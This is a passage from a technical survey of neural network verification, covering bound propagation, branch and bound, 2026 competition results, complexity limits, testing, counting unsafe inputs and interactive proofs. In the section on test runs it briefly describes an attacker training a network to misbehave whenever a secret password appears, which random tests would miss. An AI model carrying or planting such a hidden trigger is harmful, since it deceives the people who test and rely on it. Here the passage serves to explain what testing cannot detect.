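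The most direct way to guarantee a limit on the output is to enforce it. If we add a layer that computes 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − y), the result is y when y is below 1.5, and 1.5 otherwise, so the final output never exceeds 1.5, whatever the weights. *Pinet* (2025) generalises this with a last layer that replaces the output with the nearest point in an allowed set. The set has to be *convex*, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *HardNet++* (2026) handles curved constraints by correcting the output repeatedly, but it meets them only up to a small tolerance and under certain mathematical conditions.

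In principle, enforcing constraints this way need not make a network less capable. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) cites a theorem that networks with one such layer can still approximate every continuous function that satisfies the constraints. The hard part is writing the constraints as formulas about the output. For example, a final layer can easily keep a steering angle below 10 degrees, but it can keep a car on the road only if someone has worked out which angles do so in each situation.

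### Running a program on sets of values

If the system is already built, the verifier can simplify it instead. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. It replaces each set with a simpler one that contains it, so any property that holds for every value in the simpler set also holds for every value the program can produce. The method is therefore sound, but it is incomplete because the simpler set may contain values that the program never produces.

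The simplest version keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so each unit's output lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This does not prove that y ≤ 1.5, because intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x. The analysis therefore allows both to output 1 at once.

Splitting the problem at x = 0, as in the first section, solves this. In each half, one unit outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so y ≤ 1. But each further split can double the number of cases.

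Programs with loops need another technique, called *widening*. Suppose a program sets i to 0 and adds 1 as long as i is below a billion. The interval for i grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, which could take a billion rounds. When a bound keeps growing, widening replaces it with infinity. The interval becomes [0, ∞), which contains every later value, so the analysis can stop. With widening, an analysis can finish even on programs that run forever. Here it proves that i is never negative, but not that i has an upper limit. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (2022) warns that some incomplete methods succeed or fail because of seemingly unimportant program details, which surprises users.

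### Linear bounds

A verifier can prove the claim about y without splitting if it bounds each unit by straight lines. CROWN, the method that *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, works roughly like this:

1. Find a range [l, u] for the weighted sum z that enters each unit.
2. If the range lies entirely on one side of 0, the unit is linear and needs no approximation. Otherwise, bound it from above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU function at both ends of the range, and from below by a line such as 0 or z.
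3. Starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time, replace each unit by one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, use the upper line if the unit has a positive coefficient and the lower line if it has a negative one.
4. Once only the inputs are left, find the largest value of the resulting linear function. On a box, this means setting each input to its highest or lowest value, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

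In the example, both units have the range [−1, 1]. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When we add them, x cancels out:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

This works because each line still depends on x, so the verifier can tell that one unit's upper bound falls as the other's rises.

The method is fast because it never tries combinations of active and inactive units, so sixty undecided units need only sixty upper lines. The substitutions are matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. The verifier can find the ranges in step 1 by repeating the procedure for each layer in turn, which still takes polynomial time.

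The bounds are loose where a line is far from the unit's true output. At z = 0 the unit outputs 0, but the upper line is at 1/2 for the range [−1, 1] and at 0.05 for the range [−0.1, 0.1]. Linear bounds therefore work best on small input regions. The errors also tend to build up from layer to layer.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear bounds can fail on a function that looks as simple as the example. The larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so does the result. The upper line for the ReLU is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 on the result, which can be as large as 1.5.

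| Method | Upper bound on y | Upper bound on the larger of x₁ and x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Linear bounds for one unit at a time | 1 | 1.5 |
| Bounds that also relate the unit to x₂ | not needed | 1 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 |

Rewriting the network does not fully solve this. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that if a ReLU network computes the larger of two numbers, no method that approximates one unit at a time gives exact bounds on every box.

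The smallest convex region around a single ReLU unit is a triangle whose sides are the lines 0, z and the upper line. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that many fast verifiers can do no better than an optimal calculation that uses this triangle for every unit. That calculation took more than 22 CPU-years and was only slightly better than an existing fast method. The smallest harmful changes that an attack could find were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the changes the method could rule out. The true robustness radius lies between the two.

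A verifier can get past this barrier by considering several values together. When bounding the larger of two numbers, it can add the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses tighter inequalities for single units, which substantially improved verification in its experiments. It also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem.

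*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that a verifier that approximates each layer by a convex region can fail to prove a true property, however many of the layer's units it considers together. In the paper's example, the first layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two pairs also contains (1, 1). The rest of the network takes the pair (u₁, u₂) and computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This is at least 1 for every pair that can occur, but 0 at (1, 1), so the verifier can't prove that the output is positive. Multiplying the output by a large constant multiplies the error by the same constant, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

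Considering several layers together also fails to give exact bounds in general if the verifier covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, because we can always separate the two parts of such a network with enough layers that copy their input. Splitting the input region makes the bounds exact again. Adding a layer that limits the output to its true range also makes them exact without changing the function, but we would have to know that range already. Complete verifiers therefore have to combine convex approximation with something else, usually case splitting.

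### What intervals can and cannot prove

Interval bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. If we add a layer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − y) to the example, the function does not change, but interval bounds now give the exact range [0, 1] for x in [−1, 1].

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance on every box. Requiring good interval bounds therefore does not rule out an accurate network.

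Interval bounds cannot always be exact, however. With the extra layer, they still give [0, 1] for y when x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], although y is at most 0.5 on that range. A theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) implies that no ReLU network for this function has exact interval bounds on every box.

The same theorem limits classifiers. Suppose a network should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive one at 0, and should be robust to every change smaller than 1. Its output must then be 0 at −1 and 1, where the regions meet. Mirman and colleagues show that interval analysis always includes 0 among the possible outputs for some range strictly between −1 and 1, so it can't prove full robustness. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, there is a network that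 interval analysis can prove robust, but no single network works for every such radius.

The limits are stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If nine points are spaced 2 apart and their labels alternate from one point to the next, interval analysis can't prove that any such network is robust to changes of up to 0.5 at all nine points, although some of these networks are robust.

Even when a network with good interval bounds exists, it may be hard to find. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) show in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that, under standard assumptions, no efficient general method can construct one. Such a method would let us find any network's range by converting it into a network with good interval bounds, and finding that range is a hard problem.

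In practice, developers use *certified training*, which adjusts a network's weights so that a fast verifier can prove more about it. Mirman and colleagues reported that the best network trained this way for CIFAR-10 was correct and provably robust on about 60% of images, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. These proofs allow a small change to every pixel, so the 60% figure is not directly comparable with those for LipNeXt. Recent progress has been slow. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.92 percentage points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at one standard radius, and describes its gains as in line with the best recent improvements.

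Tighter bounds have not always improved training. Baader, Müller and colleagues note that the best methods in 2023 all relied on interval bounds, because tighter ones made the training problem much harder to optimise.

### Predicting whether an abstraction is precise

*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) proves that for every abstraction except trivial ones, such as the one that always answers "don't know", it is undecidable whether the abstraction is precise enough for a given program in a Turing-complete language.

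No algorithm can decide for every program whether the best possible interval analysis loses precision, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. For example, suppose a program receives either 1 or 3 as its input. The smallest interval that contains both is [1, 3], which also contains 2. The program returns 0 for the inputs 1 and 3, but for the input 2 it first runs some other program p and then returns 100. The true output is always 0, but an interval analysis has to allow for the input 2. If p halts, the best possible analysis gives [0, 100], and if p never halts, it gives [0, 0]. The analysis therefore loses precision exactly when p halts.

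Carpenter and Giacobazzi also show that, under mild conditions, neither answer is even semi-decidable. An imprecise analysis is still sound, because it never certifies an unsafe program. But when an analysis fails to certify a program, no general method can determine whether the program is unsafe or the abstraction is too imprecise. For a ReLU network that makes a single pass, we can decide this by computing the exact range of its output, but that takes exponential time in the worst case.

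### Letting the producer find the proof

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. George Necula used this difference in *proof-carrying code*, which he developed in the 1990s for running programs from untrusted sources. The user publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends a program together with a proof that it complies. The user's computer works out from the program exactly what the proof must establish, then checks each step of the proof. The user doesn't need to trust the producer or know how the proof was found. If someone changes the program in transit, either the check fails or the changed program also complies.

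For the network in our example, the producer could send the two upper lines. The ReLU function is convex, so a line that is on or above it at both ends of the range is on or above it everywhere in between. The first unit and its line are both 0 at x = −1 and both 1 at x = 1. For the second unit and its line, these values are reversed. The user then adds the lines, gets 1, and accepts the claim.

For the program that counts to a billion, the producer could send the statement "i is always between 0 and a billion". The user checks that this is true at the start, when i is 0, and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. The program adds 1 only if i is below a billion, so i can't exceed a billion. This recovers the bound that widening lost, without running the loop.

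The producer still faces all the difficulties of finding a proof, but can write the program with the proof in mind. The producer also often knows already why the program should be safe. The user's work grows with the length of the proof, which can be a problem for neural networks if the proof relies on case splitting.

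## If checking is NP-hard, why do verifiers often succeed?

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, every sound and complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks. It does not establish how often developers need to check such networks. In the latest international competition, in July 2026, the best verifier settled 94% of the instances in the main track, usually with a time limit of two minutes or less. A verifier is fast when it proves a claim after splitting only a few units. The number it must split depends on the network, the input region and how close the claim is to being false.

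### Bound, split, repeat

Most complete verifiers use *branch and bound*, which combines linear bounds with case splitting. To check that an output never exceeds some limit, the verifier proceeds like this:

1. Search for a violation by taking some inputs and adjusting them step by step to raise the output. If the output exceeds the limit, the claim is false.
2. Compute an upper bound on the output. If it is within the limit, the claim is true.
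3. Otherwise, pick an *undecided* unit, whose weighted sum z can be positive or negative. Create one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The unit is linear in each, so it no longer needs an approximation.
4. Repeat these steps for each subproblem until a violation turns up or the bounds prove every case.

The procedure always ends, because once the verifier has split every unit, each case is a linear program.

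The order of the splits can greatly affect the running time, so verifiers use a rule of thumb to pick the next unit, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes. A verifier can also split the input region. This works well for networks with few inputs, but *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) avoids it because the number of pieces grows too quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs gives 32 pieces, while halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image gives 2³⁰⁷².

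### How many cases it takes

Suppose a network receives 20 pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, finds the larger number in each pair, and adds up the results. It needs one ReLU unit per pair, and all 20 units are undecided. The true maximum is 20. Linear bounds give 1.5 for each pair, as in the previous section, so they give 30 for the sum. Splitting a unit makes the bound for its pair exact and lowers the total by 0.5. The number of cases therefore depends on the claim:

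| Claim about the output | Splits on each branch | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 30 | 0 | 1 |
| At most 29 | 2 | 4 |
| At most 25 | 10 | 1,024 |
| At most 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

Only the last claim, which leaves no margin, requires checking all 2²⁰ cases. If a claim is true by a wide margin, rough bounds are enough to prove it.

Often many of the patterns can't occur. In the network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), deciding the first unit also decides the second, so there are two cases instead of four. Verifiers also use finished cases to rule out others. NeuralSAT, which uses a technique from 3-SAT solvers, records combinations of active and inactive units that turned out to be impossible and skips every other branch that contains them.

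Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For the pairs, the extra inequality from the previous section lowers each bound from 1.5 to 1, which is enough to prove even the last claim without a split. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds inequalities of this general kind. It also computes bounds for thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU), so a tree with a million cases may be manageable, though one with 2⁶⁰ cases is not.

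### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a claim and a time limit. The networks had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters, and most time limits were between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. These are the four best tools, along with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one that never splits:

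| Tool | Claims proved | Claims refuted | Share of instances solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It had no incorrect results in the main track. NeuralSAT had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, a reminder that a sound method can still have an unsound implementation. The tools do not yet have to supply proofs when they report that a network is safe, although the organisers want to require them eventually.

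Results varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small images, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
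| Small images, transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The overall 94% does not estimate how often verification would succeed on networks in general. Nearly a third of the instances come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks have only 128 hidden units, and without those instances the figure for α,β-CROWN is 91%. Participants also voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track and could tune their tools to them. On the other hand, several image benchmarks exclude claims that a fast method could prove without splitting.

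Progress is easier to interpret when the problems stay the same. The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 ReLU units, which allow about 10⁹⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. When researchers first checked these networks in 2017, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every instance within two minutes.

### What makes an instance easy

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark combines a 275-parameter drone controller with a model of the drone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its instances, but no other tool proved any claim about it. Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 claims about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters.

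One likely reason is that some input regions are small. Some of the VGG-16 claims allow changes to only one pixel, whereas the claims about the drone cover a range of positions and speeds. In a small region, many units are *stable*, meaning always active or always inactive, so the verifier never has to split them. In the example with 20 pairs, suppose the first number in each pair lies between 0.6 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The first is then always larger, so all 20 units are stable and the linear bound is exact.

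A network can have many stable units or few while computing the same function. If z lies between 1 and 3, a unit that computes ReLU(z) is always active. We can replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z but contains two undecided units. A program called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify by destabilising units in this way. On a benchmark that mixes its networks with the originals, the two best tools still solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

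Training also helps verifiers succeed. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University produced six image classifiers by certified training, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 checks, but the unsettled share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the classifiers. The two networks below show why this share matters. The checks on both allow each colour value to change by up to 2 of its 255 levels.

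| Network | Correct | Correct and provably robust | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network's true robustness could be as high as 74.6%, so it may well be the more robust of the two, but the verifier timed out before it could prove this.

False claims are often easier to settle than true ones. SuperSimple, which only adjusts inputs to push the output towards a violation, refuted 85% as many claims as α,β-CROWN. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which only implies that some violations are hard to find. On one benchmark with deliberately hidden violations, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

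Even networks that encode 3-SAT are not hard to verify at small sizes. One benchmark converts 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, into networks using a construction similar to the one in the NP-hardness proof, and four tools solved all of them. The theorem concerns what happens as formulas grow, and it doesn't establish the size at which verification becomes impractical.

### Several GPUs and language models

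Both memory and time limit verifiers. To compute linear bounds, α,β-CROWN normally keeps the network's weights and large tables of coefficients on a single GPU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Sergei Vorobyov and Eugene Ilyushin tested two ways of using two GPUs instead.

The first way divides both the weights and the coefficients between the GPUs. For a network with about a billion weights in its hidden layer, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But the method has to use interval bounds for some units, and on deeper networks the results became much looser, though still sound. The second way stores half of the weights on each GPU and assembles one full layer at a time. It reduces peak memory less, by 34% to 39% on wide networks, but it gives the same bounds as a single GPU.

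The second method also works with branch and bound, and the researchers used it to complete a proof for a CIFAR-100 image classifier. But most of the memory then goes to the adjustable slopes that the verifier keeps for every undecided unit, so dividing up the weights doesn't solve the memory problem. Adding memory also doesn't reduce the number of cases to check.

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Flan-U-PaLM, the Google model that Schuurmans connected to an external memory, has 540 billion parameters, about 3,900 times as many as VGG-16. The two transformers in the competition are a closer comparison because they also use attention, but they have only two or three layers, and Flan-U-PaLM has about seven million times as many parameters as the larger one. Even on these small transformers, α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the instances. A tool called ACT reported proofs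 for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known violations, so the benchmark would be unlikely to expose a false report of safety.

A typical competition instance also covers only small changes to one image, while a useful claim about a language model might have to cover every prompt on some subject and every response the model could write. The sentence benchmark falls far short of this because its proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that converts each sentence into the list of numbers the classifier reads.

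### Are hard networks rare?

Perhaps the networks that are hard to verify depend on exact relationships between their weights, so that almost any small change would make them easy to verify. This would explain why verifiers succeed on trained networks, whose weights are never so precise. A similar explanation works for the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It takes exponential time on certain contrived inputs, but after random noise is added to any input, it takes polynomial time on average.

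Soltanalian's theorem from the first section shows that noise does not help every network in this way. The networks in its proof encode 3-SAT formulas for which either some assignment satisfies all the clauses or every assignment breaks at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is already NP-hard. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A limit halfway between these two values leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

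The noise affects every weight and constant, with a standard deviation of 1/2,048. Its total effect on the output is at most about 0.009m on average, which is less than the margin of about 0.017m. The answer therefore almost always stays the same, with at most an e^(−m/8) chance of changing. This requires a margin that grows with the formula. In the 3-SAT network from the section on single passes, the gap between the two cases can be as small as 1, however long the formula is, so noise in many thousands of weights could hide it.

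A verifier that is fast on average on all such noisy networks would therefore put NP inside BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers think BPP does not contain NP. If they are right, a hard network can be surrounded by others that are also hard.

This doesn't mean that training is likely to produce such networks, and Soltanalian makes no such claim. Verifiers must therefore succeed because of something more specific than imprecise weights. Wide margins, small input regions and stable units are plausible reasons, and developers can influence all three.

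### What the refutation of the ETH changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0, where n is the number of variables. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026, and both companies checked their proofs in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. The algorithm runs in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n, and it also counts all the satisfying assignments.

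Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a simplified version of OpenAI's proof by Shiva Kintali. For every ε above 0, it gives an algorithm that takes at most

C · (n + m + 1)ᶜ · 2^(εn)

steps on a formula with n variables and m clauses. If we choose ε = 0.001, the last factor is only 2 for a formula with 1,000 variables. But the constants C and c depend on ε, and they can be enormous.

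In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out when OpenAI's algorithm starts to save time. The algorithm tries all the assignments on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a formula large enough to benefit. An algorithm from 1985, which Cook also mentions, takes about 1.62ⁿ steps for n variables. For 100 variables, this is roughly 10²¹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying all the assignments, so the older algorithm has a much better guarantee on every formula that anyone could write down.

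A practical version wouldn't automatically speed up verification either. Both problems are NP-complete, so we can translate a network into a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, but the formula may be much longer than the network. Suppose a network with 1,000 ReLU units becomes a formula with a million variables, because the formula has to represent every weight and every digit. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, while splitting all the units needs at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

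Lower bounds that relied on the ETH have lost their premise, but other limits on verification rest on different assumptions:

| Assumption | A limit that relies on it | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | EXPSPACE-completeness puts some transformer checks beyond polynomial time | Proved |
| P ≠ NP | No exact verifier for ReLU networks runs in polynomial time | Open |
| NP is not contained in BPP | Random noise does not make exact checking easy for every network | Open |
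| W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable | Having few inputs does not make checking fast enough | Open |
| ETH | The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs | False |

The ETH implies the fourth assumption. Because the ETH is false, the assumption has lost some of its support, but it can still be true.

### P versus NP

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. The determinant is still easy to compute for larger tables, but the new proofs show that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

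This does not settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary algorithms can inspect and rearrange individual bits as well as add and multiply. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as still open on 3 December. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the ETH, then raised it after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

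A proof of P ≠ NP would turn the second row of the table into a theorem but wouldn't make any existing verifier slower. A proof of P = NP might not make one faster either. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) points out that such a proof need not provide a method quick enough to use. For example, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but for a network with 1,000 units it would need 10³⁰⁰ steps, more than the worst-case total of 2³⁰⁰ possible cases for an ACAS Xu network.

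## How much does accepting a small chance of error help?

Allowing a verifier a small probability of error can avoid much of the difficulty of exact checking. The randomness has to be in the check, because adding random noise to the network's weights still leaves hard cases. Random tests can show that a system of any size rarely fails, but not that it never fails. With help from a more powerful but untrusted system, a verifier can also check some claims that probably have no short proof.

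### Test runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. If we draw n inputs independently from the same distribution, the chance that none of them causes a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This is below δ if p is greater than ln(1/δ)/n. So after n runs without a failure, we can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most

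ln(1/δ)/n.

To show with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million runs, we need about 4.6 million runs without a failure, because ln 100 is about 4.6. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% only triples the number of runs, but lowering the failure rate to one in a billion multiplies it by a thousand. Here, 99% confidence means that a system that fails more than once in a million runs would pass the test at most 1% of the time, which is not the same as a 99% chance that a system that passed is this safe.

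The formula doesn't depend on the system, so a network with ten units and a language model with 540 billion parameters need the same number of runs, although each run of the language model takes far more computation. The formula also applies to Turing-complete systems if we stop every run after, say, a million steps and count unfinished runs as failures. As with bounded model checking, the result then covers only those steps.

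The bound holds only for the distribution we sampled, so it gives no protection against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Suppose an attacker has trained a network to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret password of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such passwords, so random tests will almost certainly miss the right one, but the attacker can trigger the misbehavior at will.

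Even without an adversary, the bound may be too weak. A system that answers a billion questions a day and fails on one in a million of them fails a thousand times a day. If a single failure would be catastrophic, a developer would need to run far more tests than the number of questions the system will ever answer in use.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Computing the exact failure rate is much harder than bounding it. In the 3-SAT network from the section on single passes, the unsafe inputs are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula (six of the eight in the two-clause example). Counting unsafe inputs is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which is #P-hard.

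Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, proved that counting unsafe inputs is #P-hard for binarized networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved the same for ordinary networks with inputs rounded to a fixed number of digits. They also built an exact counter, which uses a verifier to check whether a region contains both safe and unsafe inputs, and cuts the region in half if it does. On networks with 64 hidden units, the counter took more than three hours with two input variables and did not finish within 24 hours with five.

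How hard it is to estimate the number of unsafe inputs depends on the kind of error we accept. Random sampling quickly gives the share of inputs that are unsafe to within one percentage point. Estimating the number to within a factor of two is NP-hard, because the estimate must be 0 if there are no unsafe inputs and positive if there is even one.

Approximate counters therefore combine randomness with a solver for NP-complete problems. NPAQ, which Baluta and colleagues built, translates the network and the property into a logical formula. It then uses a random rule to divide the formula's solutions into buckets of roughly equal size, and the solver lists all the solutions in one bucket. For example, if there are 16,384 buckets and the solver finds 60 solutions in one of them, the estimate is 60 × 16,384 = 983,040. The method guarantees an estimate within a chosen factor of the true count,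 with a chosen confidence.

This works even if unsafe inputs are far too rare for sampling to find, but each call to the solver may take exponential time. NPAQ answered 97.1% of 1,056 questions about 84 binarized networks, each within 24 hours. The networks had between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. In one test, networks trained against adversarial inputs by either of two methods were less robust than the original.

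This effort is unnecessary for common failures. Marzari and colleagues also developed an approximate counter, which repeatedly splits the input region and keeps a random half until exact counting becomes fast. The counter took four hours to show that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in a region were unsafe for one of the ACAS Xu networks, with 99% confidence in each bound. Running the network on about 13,000 random inputs would give an equally narrow interval at that confidence, probably in less than a second.

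### Halting on almost all programs

Another way to accept some failures is to ask for an algorithm that works on most programs. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) proved that a fast algorithm decides halting for almost all Turing machines that start at the left end of a tape that is infinite only to the right. If the head moves off the left end, the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

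The algorithm runs a machine with n states for at most n steps. If the machine halts or falls off the tape before it repeats a state, the algorithm returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "don't know". It never returns a wrong answer, and the share of machines it can decide approaches 100% as n grows.

The reason is that when a machine's instructions are filled in at random, its next move on entering a new state is equally likely to be left or right, so the head wanders at random. Half of all machines fall off the tape at the first step, about an eighth at the third and about a sixteenth at the fifth. A head that keeps wandering falls off eventually with probability 1, and a machine with many states will probably do so before it repeats a state.

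The algorithm succeeds because almost all of these machines break down before they do anything interesting. The proof does not work for tapes that are infinite in both directions, where Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that about 13.5% of machines are easy to decide, because they contain no instruction to halt. They also warn that such results depend on what counts as a program. If we counted every text as a C++ program, almost all programs would be easy to decide, because they wouldn't compile. Neither programmers nor training methods pick programs at random, so we can learn very little from the theorem about the programs they produce.

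### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power answers questions from a polynomial-time verifier that can flip coins. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, but no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

One protocol lets the verifier check an exact count of unsafe inputs. Suppose a system has two on-off inputs, a and b, and is unsafe if at least one is on. The prover claims that three of the four possible inputs are unsafe. We first write the rule as a formula that also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1:

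P(a, b) = a + b − ab.

This is 1 for the unsafe inputs and 0 for the safe one, so the claim is that the four values of P add up to 3. The protocol checks this as follows:

1. The prover sends a formula for g(a) = P(a, 0) + P(a, 1), which is a + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 5. The prover's formula gives g(5) = 6, and the verifier now has to check this value.
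3. The prover sends a formula for h(b) = P(5, b), which is 5 − 4b. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 3. It computes P(5, 3) = −7 itself and checks that h(3) is also −7.

Now suppose the prover claims that all four inputs are unsafe. It has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2a + 1, whose values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 1 + 3 = 4. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false formula is almost certainly wrong at a random point. At a = 5 it gives 11 instead of 6. The prover then has to defend this false value with another false formula, which the verifier almost certainly exposes in the last step.

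The protocol takes n rounds for n inputs, although the sum has 2ⁿ terms. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers from growing too long. For a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a dishonest prover has a chance of success below 10⁻²⁹⁰.

A system is safe exactly when its number of unsafe inputs is 0, so a fast verifier can check the safety of any quantised network by using an interactive proof to verify that count. This works even though some safe networks probably have no short ordinary proof. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the protocol for counting, and Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the limit of what interactive proofs with one prover can check. This result is known as IP = PSPACE. Such a proof can settle whether a program with limited memory halts,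 but it can't settle the EXPSPACE-complete questions about transformers or any undecidable problem.

The prover still has to add up exponentially many terms, or find some shortcut. Interaction reduces only the verifier's work.

### Debate before a weak judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. To analyse the idea, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a judge can solve the problems in P alone, and those in NP if it has one written argument to check. If two debaters take turns and both play optimally, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE without using randomness.

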